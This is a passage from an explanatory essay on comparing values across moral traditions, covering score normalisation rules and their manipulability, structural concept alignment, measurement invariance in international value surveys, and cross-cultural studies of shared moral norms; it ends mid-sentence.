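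### How an extra option changes the winner

Suppose someone adds a policy T, which A's members score at 0 and B's members at −10. No tradition prefers T to anything else on the list. But T doubles B's range, so B's scaled scores for P and S rise from 0 to 0.5, while Q and R stay at 1. Range scaling now gives P 1.5 and Q 1.05, so adding T changes the winner from Q to P.

Variance scaling still picks P after T joins the list, but it is sensitive to duplicates. If someone splits P into two policies that differ only in name, A's standard deviation rises to about 48.21 and B's falls to about 4.90. P's total falls to 2.07 and Q's rises to 2.14, so Q wins. The mediator could avoid this by letting the two copies share the weight that P had alone, but would then need a way to decide which policies are copies. (Range scaling isn't affected, since a copy leaves the best and worst scores unchanged.)

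People can also exploit these rules by misreporting their values. Under variance scaling with the original four policies, P wins if B's members report their scores honestly. If they pretend not to care about R and report 0, 10, 0 and 0, their scores are less spread out, so their preference for Q counts for more and Q wins by 2.43 to 2.35. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the problem with MacAskill and colleagues, notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that every normalisation that respects unanimity and isn't a dictatorship can be affected by irrelevant options and by lying. He writes that "in a certain sense, this work failed", because they were looking for a principled rule and none clearly stood out.

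It can be reasonable to let other options matter, though. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case from David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under the first plan, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first plan, but it is plainly worse. Including possibilities that nobody is proposing, such as the four children's own deaths, can show how little they have at stake. Suppose that for each child death scores 0, 1,000 toys score 0.999, and either 1,001 toys or being cured scores 1. The second plan then wins by 4.996 to 4. But if the scaling covers only the two plans, each child gives 1 to the preferred plan and 0 to the other, and the first plan wins by 4 to 1.

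Arrow required a rule to ignore people's preferences about unavailable options. Peitler and Schlag prove that if one relaxes this requirement and keeps several other conditions on rationality, unanimity and equal treatment, the only possible rule is to sum range-scaled scores. The range then covers every option that is possible in the setting. If one instead lets the result depend on which options are available, summing range-scaled scores is again the only possible rule, but the range covers only the available options. The kindergarten case is a strong reason to prefer the wider range.

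Another reason is that scaling each decision separately can lead in a circle. Suppose three traditions have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and rank three policies like this:

- the tradition with weight 0.4 ranks Z first, then Y, then X
- one with weight 0.3 ranks X first, then Z, then Y
- the other with weight 0.3 ranks Y first, then X, then Z.

When only two policies are available, every normalisation rescales the gap between them to the same size for each tradition, so the policy backed by more weight wins. Y then beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z.

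Scaling across all possible decisions avoids the circularity. It also lets a tradition treat some decisions as more serious than others, as a follower of Kant might treat the decision whether to lie. But someone has to specify which decisions are possible and how likely each one is. MacAskill and colleagues use the probabilities a person starts with, before having any evidence. Two traditions may start with different probabilities, and if they also disagree about evidence, they may have no agreed way to choose between the two sets.

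### What could justify an exchange rate

Someone who scales two traditions' scores might be claiming as fact that the scaled numbers show how much is at stake for each. The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that range scaling is the only way to compare strengths of preference between people. Range scaling is appealing if getting everything one wants is the same achievement for anyone, but people who have learned to expect little may be satisfied with very little. The scores also don't show what is being valued. If P would end a famine among A's people, and B's scores concern the date of a festival, range scaling gives the festival as much weight as the famine. Variance scaling picks P, but only because of how A's scores happen to be spread, and not because P would end a famine.

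Or the claim might be that it is unfair for a group with very intense preferences, such as A, to win every time, even if its members really do have more at stake. This worry is reasonable but needs its own defence, because people with more to lose usually have a stronger claim. MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. That objection is weaker for traditions, because they have living members.

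Finally, there may be no fact about how the scales compare, and normalisation may only be a convenient way to reach an agreement. Researchers who study voting and the division of goods often treat it this way. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, finds that papers that normalise people's utilities tend to cite earlier papers that did the same, or to give one or two reasons. Such a convention can be useful, but it is not evidence that A and B gain equally.

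Each tradition's members could also be asked for the exchange rate, but they might disagree. Suppose A's members think a B point is worth 2 A points, and B's members think it is worth 20. The average is 11, so Q wins. The same answers can be stated as an A point being worth 0.5 or 0.05 B points. The average is then 0.275, which makes a B point worth about 3.6 A points, so P wins. *Objective interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Roberts, 1996) proves more generally that, under fairly mild conditions, if the parties' comparisons cover only levels and differences, the only way to combine them is to adopt one party's. If the comparisons also have a true zero, they can be combined, but by multiplying powers of the numbers, not by averaging them.

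### Matching concepts by their relations

So far, A and B have scored the same four policies. But when two traditions describe their values in different words, an observer has to find out which concepts correspond before converting units. One approach is to ignore the words and compare how the concepts relate to each other within each tradition.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, used this approach to translate words without a dictionary. They started with a representation of each word, computed separately in each language, and measured the distance between every two words of the same language. They then searched for the matching of words that made the two sets of distances agree as closely as possible. In symbols, the method looks for the matching *Γ* that minimises

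∑ (*D*ᵢₖ − *D′*ⱼₗ)² *Γ*ᵢⱼ *Γ*ₖₗ.

Here *D*ᵢₖ is the distance between words *i* and *k* in one language, *D′*ⱼₗ is the distance between words *j* and *l* in the other, and *Γ*ᵢⱼ is how strongly the method pairs *i* with *j*. The sum runs over all combinations of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The method never measures a distance between words of different languages.

Suppose that in one tradition mercy and fairness are 1 apart, fairness and severity are 1 apart, and mercy and severity are 2 apart. Another tradition has three concepts, X, Y and Z, with the same distances in that order. Mercy is a poor match for Y, because Y is 1 away from both X and Z, while mercy is 2 away from severity. Pairing mercy with X, fairness with Y and severity with Z fits perfectly, but so does pairing mercy with Z, fairness with Y and severity with X. An observer who relied only on the distances couldn't tell which pairing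 is right, and might translate a tradition's word for mercy as "severity".

More concepts can help. Suppose the first tradition also has a concept of pity, 0.5 from mercy, 1.5 from fairness and 2.5 from severity, and the other has a concept W at the same distances from X, Y and Z. Then only one matching fits perfectly, and it pairs mercy with X. However, larger systems can be symmetrical too. Schwartz arranges his ten basic values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. If they were evenly spaced, one could turn the circle to ten positions, or flip it and turn it to ten more, and all 20 matchings would fit equally well. If they were almost evenly spaced, small errors in the data might decide which matching fit best. Real data can also have exact or approximate symmetry of this kind, and Takeda (2025) tests faster algorithms on such data in *Gromov-Wasserstein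 Problem with Cyclic Symmetry*.

Colours are a good test of the method because researchers can check the matches afterwards. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, asked people to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 93 colours. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair 93 colours one to one, so they ran the search 200 times from different starting points and kept the best fit. Between groups with typical colour vision, the method paired an average of 51% of colours with exactly the same colour, compared with about 1% by chance. Between people with typical vision and people who were mostly red-green colour-blind, the figure was only 3.8%. Yet the two groups' similarity ratings had a fairly high correlation of 0.66 in one such comparison, which shows that two systems can look alike overall and still not match concept by concept.

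Kawakita and colleagues treat a good match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experience. An earlier study, *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues, 2023), matched 91.4% of the colours between people and GPT-4, a language model that received the colours only as written codes. This match does not show that GPT-4 likes the colours that people like.

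Two traditions might likewise agree exactly about how mercy, fairness and severity relate, while one scores them at 9, 5 and 1 and the other at 1, 5 and 9. Using the gaps between these scores as the distances wouldn't help, because the gaps are the same in both traditions. The method would fit equally well if it paired what one tradition values most with what the other values least. In some studies, researchers also remove differences in scale before they start. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), for example, describes first equalising the two sets of similarities to remove overall differences in size. That makes sense for comparing structure, but it discards information that someone comparing strengths would want.

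### Which assumptions are ethical

Structural matching depends mainly on factual assumptions. It assumes that the distances reflect what people mean, that the two traditions organise their concepts in similar ways, and that the structure is irregular enough for only one matching to fit. Evidence could show any of these assumptions to be false. For example, bilingual speakers could check the matches.

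Adding up scores requires ethical assumptions too. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d'Aspremont and Gevers describe some of the field's conditions as filters on ethically relevant information. A mediator who ranks policies by their total scores gives a gain the same weight whether it goes to a tradition that is doing well or to one that is doing badly. That is an ethical position, even if the mediator adopted it only because differences were easier to measure than levels.

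Harsanyi's requirement to respect shared preferences can be a problem when people want the same thing for incompatible reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. Similarly, two traditions might both favour a war because each expects its own god to win it. Respecting their shared preference means deciding that what people want should count even when at least one side is mistaken about the facts.

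Equal treatment also requires deciding whether to treat traditions or individuals equally. Suppose tradition A has 1,000 members and tradition B has 10 million. If the traditions get equal say, each member of A has 10,000 times as much influence as a member of B. If every person gets equal say, A's members will hardly ever affect the result.

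## Do value surveys measure the same thing in every country?

In the policy example, the two traditions scored their options in units that nobody could compare. International surveys may have a similar problem even though everyone gets the same questions and answer sheet, because people in two countries may tick the same box for different reasons. Methodologists have tests for this. The best-known value questionnaires often fail them, and methodologists disagree about how much the failures matter.

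### Three questionnaires

Schwartz intended the ten basic values to cover the core values of every culture, and Schwartz and Bardi derived them from requirements that all people face. The values form a circle in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) and universalism (concern for everyone and for nature). Someone who gives unusual weight to power should therefore tend to give more weight to achievement, which is next to it, and less to universalism, which is opposite. The European Social Survey uses a short version of the questionnaire, with 21 portraits of imaginary people. Respondents say how much each person is like them, so they don't have to rate abstract words such as "tradition".

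The World Values Survey has run in rounds since 1981. Its sixth round covered 60 countries and 89,565 people, according to Boris Sokolov's *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (2021). The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the survey to draw a cultural map of the world, which places each country by its average score on two dimensions. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. Welzel later replaced the second dimension with an index of "emancipative values", which combines twelve questions about autonomy, gender equality, personal choice (divorce, abortion and homosexuality) and having a voice in public life.

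The third questionnaire, MFQ-2, comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that cultures build their moralities on a small set of intuitions available to everyone. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a revision of the theory's older questionnaire. It has 36 statements, such as "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue", and people rate how well each describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. The statements cover care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The older version combined equality and proportionality into a single foundation, fairness, but someone may think that everyone should have about the same (equality), that harder workers should earn more (proportionality), or both.

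These questionnaires don't share a scale. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to give such tests to language models, points out that a self-direction score on Schwartz's scale has no direct equivalent on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Whether a single questionnaire gives comparable scores in two countries is a separate problem.

### Loadings and intercepts

Methodologists usually describe an answer to a survey question like this:

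response = intercept + loading × value + error.

The value is what the question is supposed to measure, such as how much someone cares about loyalty, and nobody can observe it directly. The loading is how much the response rises when the value rises by one point. The intercept includes anything that raises or lowers responses regardless of a person's values, such as a flattering translation or a habit of agreeing with statements. The error is random and averages out over many people.

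Suppose people in two countries value loyalty equally, with a true average of 3. The loading is 1 in both countries, but the intercept is 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The average responses are then 0 + 1 × 3 = 3.0 and 0.8 + 1 × 3 = 3.8. The second country seems to value loyalty more, but the difference comes entirely from the intercept. Interviewing more people would not remove it, because averaging reduces only random error.

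A different loading also distorts comparisons within a country. If the second country's intercept were 0 but its loading were 0.5, its average response would be 1.5, and a true gap of two points between its old and young people would look like a gap of one point.

Measurement invariance has three levels, and each adds a requirement to the one before.

| Level | What must match in every country | What researchers can then compare |
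|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | Whether the same values appear as separate dimensions |
| Metric | The loadings | How large differences are within each country, and how the value varies with age, income or other attitudes |
| Scalar | The intercepts | Countries' average scores |

Metric invariance means that a survey's scale has the same unit in each country, and scalar invariance means that it also has the same zero, with "unit" and "zero" used as they were for societies A, B and C.

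Even the first level can fail, as one statement that Atari and colleagues tested while developing MFQ-2 shows. The statement, which isn't in the final version, read "It is not my problem that someone else has suffered in their life", and people who care about others should reject it. In the United States, agreement correlated at −0.35 with care scores on the older questionnaire. In India the correlation was −0.05, so the statement barely measured how much Indian respondents cared.

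To test for invariance, researchers usually fit one statistical model to all the countries at once. They first let each country have its own loadings and intercepts, then force the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts too. If the model fits much worse after one of these steps, that level of invariance fails. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when a model fits well. By one widely used rule, the CFI should not fall by more than 0.01 at each step.

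Psychologists often skip these tests. *The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* (2023) found such tests for only 4% of 929 comparisons between groups. Of 174 new tests of such comparisons, 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. The comparisons came from psychology in general, so the problem isn't limited to research on culture.

### What the strict tests found

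Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, concluded that the survey's main value scores don't seem very comparable outside a small number of advanced post-industrial democracies. They couldn't fit their model to all 98 countries together because the calculation didn't converge. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, reports the same problem with a similar index.

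In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) extended the test to ten groups of countries that Welzel calls cultural zones, such as Latin America and the "Islamic East". The index failed even configural invariance. To get the model to work, Sokolov had to drop the question about protecting freedom of speech in five of the ten zones, and the question about whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce in three. Part of the problem may be technical, because people answer the freedom of speech question by ranking goals, and ordinary factor analysis doesn't suit rankings. But the gender equality questions use ordinary ratings, and they failed too. If the index isn't comparable between zones, the position of each zone on one axis of Welzel's version of the map may be wrong by an unknown amount.

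Only the three questions about personal choice correlated with one another in every zone. A model with three questions fits perfectly before any restrictions, so its CFI starts at 1.000. It fell to 0.911 when Sokolov required the loadings to be equal, and to 0.557 when he required the intercepts to be equal too. By the strict test, researchers can't compare even the averages for these three questions.

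Schwartz's portraits have done better. Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz tested them in 2008 with data from 20 countries in the European Social Survey. They found metric invariance, as Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) also note in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, but not scalar invariance. Researchers could therefore compare how strongly tradition goes with opposition to immigration in Poland and Portugal, but not how much people in each country value tradition. They could also distinguish only seven values, because three pairs of neighbours on the circle, such as power and achievement, were too closely related. Nearly all the countries were European, which makes this an easier test than that of the World Values Survey.

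### Allowing small differences

Loadings and intercepts are unlikely to be exactly equal across sixty countries, and exact equality may not be necessary. Researchers have two main ways of relaxing the requirement, which make different assumptions about how the loadings and intercepts differ between countries.

Approximate invariance lets each country's loadings and intercepts vary a little around the average, and the researcher chooses how much. With a variance of 0.01, for example, about 95% of them should lie within 0.2 of the average. The method works best when there are many small deviations that cancel out, and it can mislead when a few countries differ greatly from the rest.

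With this tolerance, the questions on personal choice passed across the ten zones, but the result depended on which question served as the anchor. Sokolov had to fix the anchor's loading and intercept in every zone to give the scale a unit and a zero. The model fitted when the anchor was the question about divorce, but not when it was the one about homosexuality. All the versions fitted once he raised the variance to 0.05. He also used 0.05 to compare individual countries, and found approximate invariance in most rounds of the survey. However, Sokolov's later paper cites newer simulations which suggest that a variance of 0.005 to 0.01 may be necessary to rank countries accurately, which would make the comparison between countries less secure.

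In the fourth round, the model fitted acceptably only after Sokolov removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. In several mainly Muslim countries, people's views on homosexuality were only weakly related to their views on abortion and divorce. Sokolov suggests this is because Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but allows abortion and divorce in some circumstances. If he is right, the three issues don't form a single topic there as they do elsewhere, and the questions themselves aren't faulty. A researcher who dropped those countries to save the scale would also discard a finding about their values.

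The alignment method instead assumes that most questions work in nearly the same way everywhere and a few work very differently. Suppose two countries' average answers to five questions, each with a loading of 1, differ by 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.1. A plain average would put the difference in values at 0.46. Alignment would put it at about 0.3 and treat the fifth question as one that works differently in the two countries. But the data would look the same if the first four questions were all biased by the same amount and only the fifth worked properly, in which case the true difference would be 1.1.

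Researchers have suggested that alignment is reliable if no more than 20%, 25% or 29% of the loadings and intercepts deviate. In a later paper, Sokolov applied alignment to three questions about whether free elections, civil rights and equal rights for women are essential to democracy. The intercepts deviated in 37% to 55% of the 60 countries, well above any of these limits. Yet when he simulated data from the fitted model, the method recovered the countries' averages almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.98. This is encouraging, but the simulation assumes the fitted model is true, so it can't show whether the model is right about which questions are faulty.

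### Moral foundations in 19 countries

Atari and colleagues used alignment to compare MFQ-2 scores from 3,902 people in 19 countries, including Nigeria, Japan, Peru and Saudi Arabia. They judged that the same six dimensions appeared in every country, based on a CFI of 0.896. Sokolov looked for at least 0.9 or 0.95, so another researcher might have considered this too low. Hardly any loadings deviated. For five of the six dimensions, the share of deviating intercepts was within the 25% limit that they used, ranging from 5.3% for care to 24.6% for loyalty, which was just inside it. Purity exceeded the limit, at 39.5%. The least comparable statement, that people should treat the human body like a temple, was more closely related to authority than to purity.

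Purity was also the foundation most strongly correlated with cultural distance from the United States. The correlation with people's scores was 0.43 for purity, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the other five foundations. But purity averages are the hardest to compare across countries, so the size of this pattern is uncertain. The pattern itself may well be real, since much of the difficulty in comparing purity scores came from Argentina and Chile.

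The relationships among the six foundations also varied by country. Concern for equality was almost unrelated to concern for proportionality in Belgium (a correlation of −0.04), but people in the United Arab Emirates who cared more about one tended to care more about the other (0.47). In the United States, care and equality formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority, purity and proportionality formed another. Ireland and New Zealand had similar clusters. In Peru, equality clustered with purity, and most other countries had a single cluster.

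Atari and colleagues also calculated how strongly each foundation was connected to the rest. The most strongly connected foundation was authority in 14 of the 19 countries, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Two countries can therefore share all six dimensions, and even have the same average scores, while people who score high on one foundation tend to score differently on the others in each country. Differences between men and women varied by country too, and were slightly smaller in countries culturally closer to the United States.

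### Is invariance the right thing to ask for?

Welzel and Inglehart think invariance tests check for the wrong thing. One of their arguments is that answer scales have fixed ends, so answers can't vary much when a country's average is close to one end. Suppose half of a country's people accept divorce and half accept abortion. The answers could be perfectly correlated, because the same half might accept both. In another country, half accept divorce and 95% accept abortion. Even if everyone who accepts divorce also accepts abortion, the correlation can't exceed about 0.23, because the answers about abortion hardly vary. An invariance test might then indicate that the questions don't belong together in the second country. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-invariance?* that much non-invariance arises this way, from the differences in averages that researchers want to study.

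Another argument is that an index can be valid even when its parts don't go together. For example, one family may have cattle and no savings and another savings and no cattle, yet both can be equally wealthy. Thermometers are different, because a fever raises all their readings together, so thermometers that disagree must be faulty. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, treat emancipative values more like wealth. They argue that the parts of an index can be unrelated among individuals while its country averages are still strongly linked to other things, such as democracy. They consider these outside links the best evidence that the index is valid.

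Meuleman and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022) that Welzel and colleagues give too little reason to think of values in this way. They also point out that factor analysis designed for ordered answers can handle responses bunched at one end of a scale. Finally, they object that checking an index against outside measures already assumes its scores are comparable.

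A hypothetical example shows why the last objection is serious. Suppose that people in four countries value free speech equally and trust strangers equally, but differ by country in how readily they agree with statements. This adds 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the countries' averages on both questions. The two sets of averages will be perfectly correlated, but only because of the habit of agreeing. Sokolov ran a simulation of this kind to show how country-level bias can strengthen such correlations. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make the general point in the title of their commentary, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*.

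Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered both replies in *Against the Mainstream*, where they offer a mathematical proof that differences in averages on closed scales produce non-invariance. They are probably right that a failed invariance test is often weak evidence about whether two countries differ, but that doesn't make the size of the difference trustworthy. The comparison with wealth also brings back the problem of exchange rates. An accountant can add cattle to savings because cattle have a price, but there is no established rate at which support for divorce makes up for indifference to free speech, so the researchers building the index have to choose the weights.

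More recent papers take positions in between. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, argues that researchers can still learn from data that fail the invariance test, and that passing it doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire works the same way everywhere. *The mismeasure of comparability* agrees that data shouldn't have to pass the test before researchers compare countries, but questions the use of correlations with outside measures instead of the test.

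### When every answer shifts together

The equation shows how a survey can wrongly pass the test. Suppose a survey has three questions about loyalty, each with a loading of 1, and the true average is 3 in both countries. If only the first question has an intercept of 0.8 instead of 0 in the second country, that country's averages are 3.8, 3.0 and 3.0, and the first question stands out. If all three questions have an intercept of 0.8, the averages are all 3.8. A country with a true average of 3.8 and intercepts of 0 would produce the same averages, so no invariance test can detect the shift.

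Differences in how people use the rating scale may have affected the MFQ-2 scores. Of the 19 countries, Japan had the lowest average for every foundation except purity, and Egypt had the highest for every foundation except authority. Egyptians may care more than the Japanese about nearly everything moral, but they may also be readier to say that a statement describes them extremely well.

One common correction, which Schwartz recommends for the ten basic values, is to subtract each person's average over all the questions. Doing this roughly with the country averages changes the picture:

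| | Japan | Egypt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity, as reported | 2.63 | 4.19 | 1.56 |
| Purity, minus the country's overall average | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Care, as reported | 3.03 | 4.38 | 1.35 |
| Care, minus the country's overall average | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The gap in purity almost disappears, and care now has slightly more relative weight in Japan. This correction makes sense if values are defined by their relative importance. But it assumes that people everywhere care about morality equally overall. If Egyptians care more, the correction removes a real difference.

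Shifts can also hide differences. People asked whether they are hard-working or loyal tend to compare themselves with people around them, and those people differ from one country to another. Steven Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect in a 2002 paper. Experts on culture agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but standard questionnaires didn't show it. When the researchers changed the group people compared themselves with, the expected differences grew.

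In an extreme case, everyone might report 3 plus the difference between their own value and their country's average. If the true averages are 4 and 2, the reported average will be 3 in both countries. Someone with a true value of 4 will answer 3 in the first country, where 4 is average, and 5 in the second, where it is two points above average. The answers still rank people correctly within each country, but they no longer show the difference between the countries. If the same thing happens with every question, the survey will pass an invariance test.

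### Vignettes as anchors

In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed a way to correct for different standards. They had asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans did, which was hard to believe because Mexican voters had recently removed a party that had governed for about seventy years, while Chinese citizens had no competitive national elections.

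The researchers also asked people to rate the influence of several imaginary characters who lacked clean drinking water. One supported an opposition candidate who had promised to deal with the problem and seemed likely to win. The character with the least influence couldn't vote, thought that nobody in the government cared, and suffered in silence. These descriptions are called anchoring vignettes because they serve as fixed points for comparing people's ratings of themselves. About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below that of the character who suffered in silence, while a much smaller share of the Mexicans did. When the researchers compared people's ratings of themselves with their ratings of the characters, Mexico ranked above China. The Chinese respondents apparently used a lower standard for what counts as having a say.

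The method depends on two assumptions. People must rate the characters by the same standard they use for themselves, which they may not do if they are modest about themselves but generous to strangers. People in different countries must also understand each vignette in the same way, apart from random error. If both assumptions hold, a researcher can use even one character to sort respondents into those below, level with or above a common point, and can use several characters to rank them more finely.

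The second assumption is plausible for political influence, because the vignettes describe plain facts about votes and water, but it is harder to satisfy for values. Suppose a vignette describes a woman who lends her brother her rent money, and people rate how loyal she is. In one country, nearly everyone may think she only did what any sister must do. In another, people may admire her sacrifice or think it has nothing to do with loyalty. Their ratings would differ because they disagree about what loyalty requires, and a researcher who used the vignette as an anchor would remove that disagreement from the results.

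## Which moral values do societies share, and where do they differ?

Researchers can look for shared values in the records of anthropologists, who have spent well over a century living with people around the world and writing down what they praise and condemn. These records include many small societies that international surveys rarely reach. They are useful for learning whether people hold a value, but much less useful for learning how much it matters to them.

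### Seven kinds of cooperation

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used such records to test a theory called morality-as-cooperation, which holds that moral rules solve problems that keep coming up when people live together. For example, when two people want the same thing and both would lose by fighting over it, they can avoid a fight if one shows strength and the other gives way, if they divide the thing, or if both accept that it belongs to whoever had it first. The theory therefore predicts that people will admire bravery, deference to superiors, fair division and respect for property. Other problems lead to rules about helping one's family, helping one's group and returning favours.

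The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms in 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of good ethnography. Curry and Mullins read all the paragraphs and marked whether each one showed that people considered any of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and the three settled disagreements by discussion.

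| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Paragraphs calling it bad | Societies where coders found it praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Bravery | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |

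The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs reported that the Chuuk approved of respecting property, so Curry and colleagues think one value had overridden another in this case.

A paragraph counted against the theory only if it described one of the behaviours as bad. A society where nobody had written about bravery, for example, counted neither for nor against it. This is reasonable, because the coders tended to find more of the seven values where they had more paragraphs to read. But it leaves little evidence about fair division. If a quarter of all societies disapproved of it, and the nine societies with evidence on it were a random sample, there would still be a 7.5% chance (0.75⁹) that all nine approved. The evidence about property is much stronger.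 Even if only one society in twenty disapproved of respecting property, the chance of finding no disapproval among 54 societies would be about 6%.

Researchers have since searched ethnographies of another 196 societies by computer for words associated with each of the seven values. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people got their food. The first result is therefore less likely to have depended on the choice of 60 societies or the judgement of three readers. However, both studies drew on the same archive, so both would reflect any habits of the ethnographers who wrote it. When an ethnographer writes that people respect "property", the word may cover several local ideas, just as "loyalty" might for society C.

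### What a shared list leaves open

The categories are also broad. Taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises both counted as reciprocity, so a society that admires revenge and one that admires forgiveness would both count as evidence that reciprocity is considered good everywhere. Dividing the spoils equally and dividing them according to effort both counted as fair. Respect for property required only that people didn't steal from their own group, so societies with and without slavery could both qualify. Curry and colleagues note that societies varied considerably in who could own what, including whether people could own each other.

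The coders also recorded only whether a value was present. They had the impression that some societies put family above the group and others did the reverse, but they couldn't measure this. The findings are compatible with all 5,040 possible rankings of the seven values. David Wong, in a comment published with the paper, gives an example of such a difference within one tradition. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both valued family and justice, but they disagreed about what to do when the two conflict.

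A study that looks only for seven values will not find others. The psychologist Paul Bloom, also commenting on *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, points out that people everywhere seem to care about sex and how others treat the dead, in ways that have little obvious connection with cooperation. Curry and colleagues reply that sexual morality may be about cooperation, since marriage, for example, helps people raise children together. They could be right, but if almost any rule can be given a cooperative purpose afterwards, finding such purposes is weak support for the theory. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts instead from societies' own lists of acts that people believed would bring divine punishment, on the grounds that existing theories may not cover all the moral concerns of non-Western societies.

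### Who comes first

Some studies test whether people rank things in the same order, which requires more agreement than sharing a list of values. *Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern* uses data from 6,665 people in 41 cultural groups, who sorted 30 beings and things into four rings by how much moral concern they deserved. Earlier studies in English-speaking countries had found a typical order, with family and friends first, then members of one's own group, outsiders such as foreign citizens, the environment and finally criminals. Of the 13 separate rankings that make up this order, 11 held on average across the 41 groups.

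An average can hide many local exceptions. *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that only 21 of the 41 groups placed foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. The ranking was also closer to the American one in countries culturally closer to the United States. The participants were university students. More educated people tend to have values closer to those of WEIRD countries, so the study may overstate how much whole populations agree.

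People within the same country also disagree about how much moral worth forests and foreigners have. *Cross-Cultural Insights into Moral Expansiveness* combined student samples with nationally representative surveys of 640,178 people. At least a quarter of participants valued nature more than other humans, and about 35% did the opposite. National characteristics such as wealth and environmental performance explained only 5–7% of the variation in how much moral worth people assigned.

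Two societies can rank groups of people in the same order of moral concern and still differ in how far that concern extends. People in one may care most about relatives and less about foreigners, while people in another care about relatives but not about foreigners at all. *Moral Expansiveness Around the World* (2022), which covered 36 countries, linked narrower moral concern to low trust in other people and to a belief that economic inequality was high.

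### Intentions

In many legal systems, someone who takes another person's bag by mistake is not a thief. *Small-scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) compares how people in eight small-scale societies and two Western ones judge mistakes like this. Participants heard stories in which, for example, a man takes a bag from a market or puts insecticide in the local water supply, sometimes knowing what he is doing and sometimes not. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused reasonable mistakes. In some other societies, people judged the man who thought the insecticide was harmless to be as bad, or nearly as bad, as one who poisoned the water on purpose.

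In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021), Barrett and the neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe argue against concluding that some cultures care about intentions and others only about results. They point out that every society in the 2016 study accepted some reasons, such as self-defence, as an excuse for hitting someone. Differences in how severely each society judged particular stories also accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in how much weight societies gave to intentions overall.

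*The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) describes attitudes to incest in Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings failed crops and dead children even if the couple didn't know they were related, and innocent people must help pay for the rituals that repair the damage. But when someone kills a neighbour's chicken, they distinguish clearly between an accident, which calls for an apology and compensation, and a deliberate act, which leads to a village assembly and punishment.

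A single score for how much intentions matter in each culture can therefore hide disagreements between cultures. Suppose a mistake removes 80% of the blame for theft and 20% of the blame for poisoning in one society, and the figures are reversed in another. Both societies would score 50%, although they would disagree about nearly every case.

### Distant wrongs and runaway trolleys

People who condemn the same acts may not think their judgement applies equally everywhere. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and two Californian cities. The stories included a man beating his wife, a trader cheating a stranger and a rape. People rated each act from "extremely bad" to "extremely good", then rated it again supposing that a local authority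 had called it "not bad", that it happened long ago, or that it happened in a distant society.

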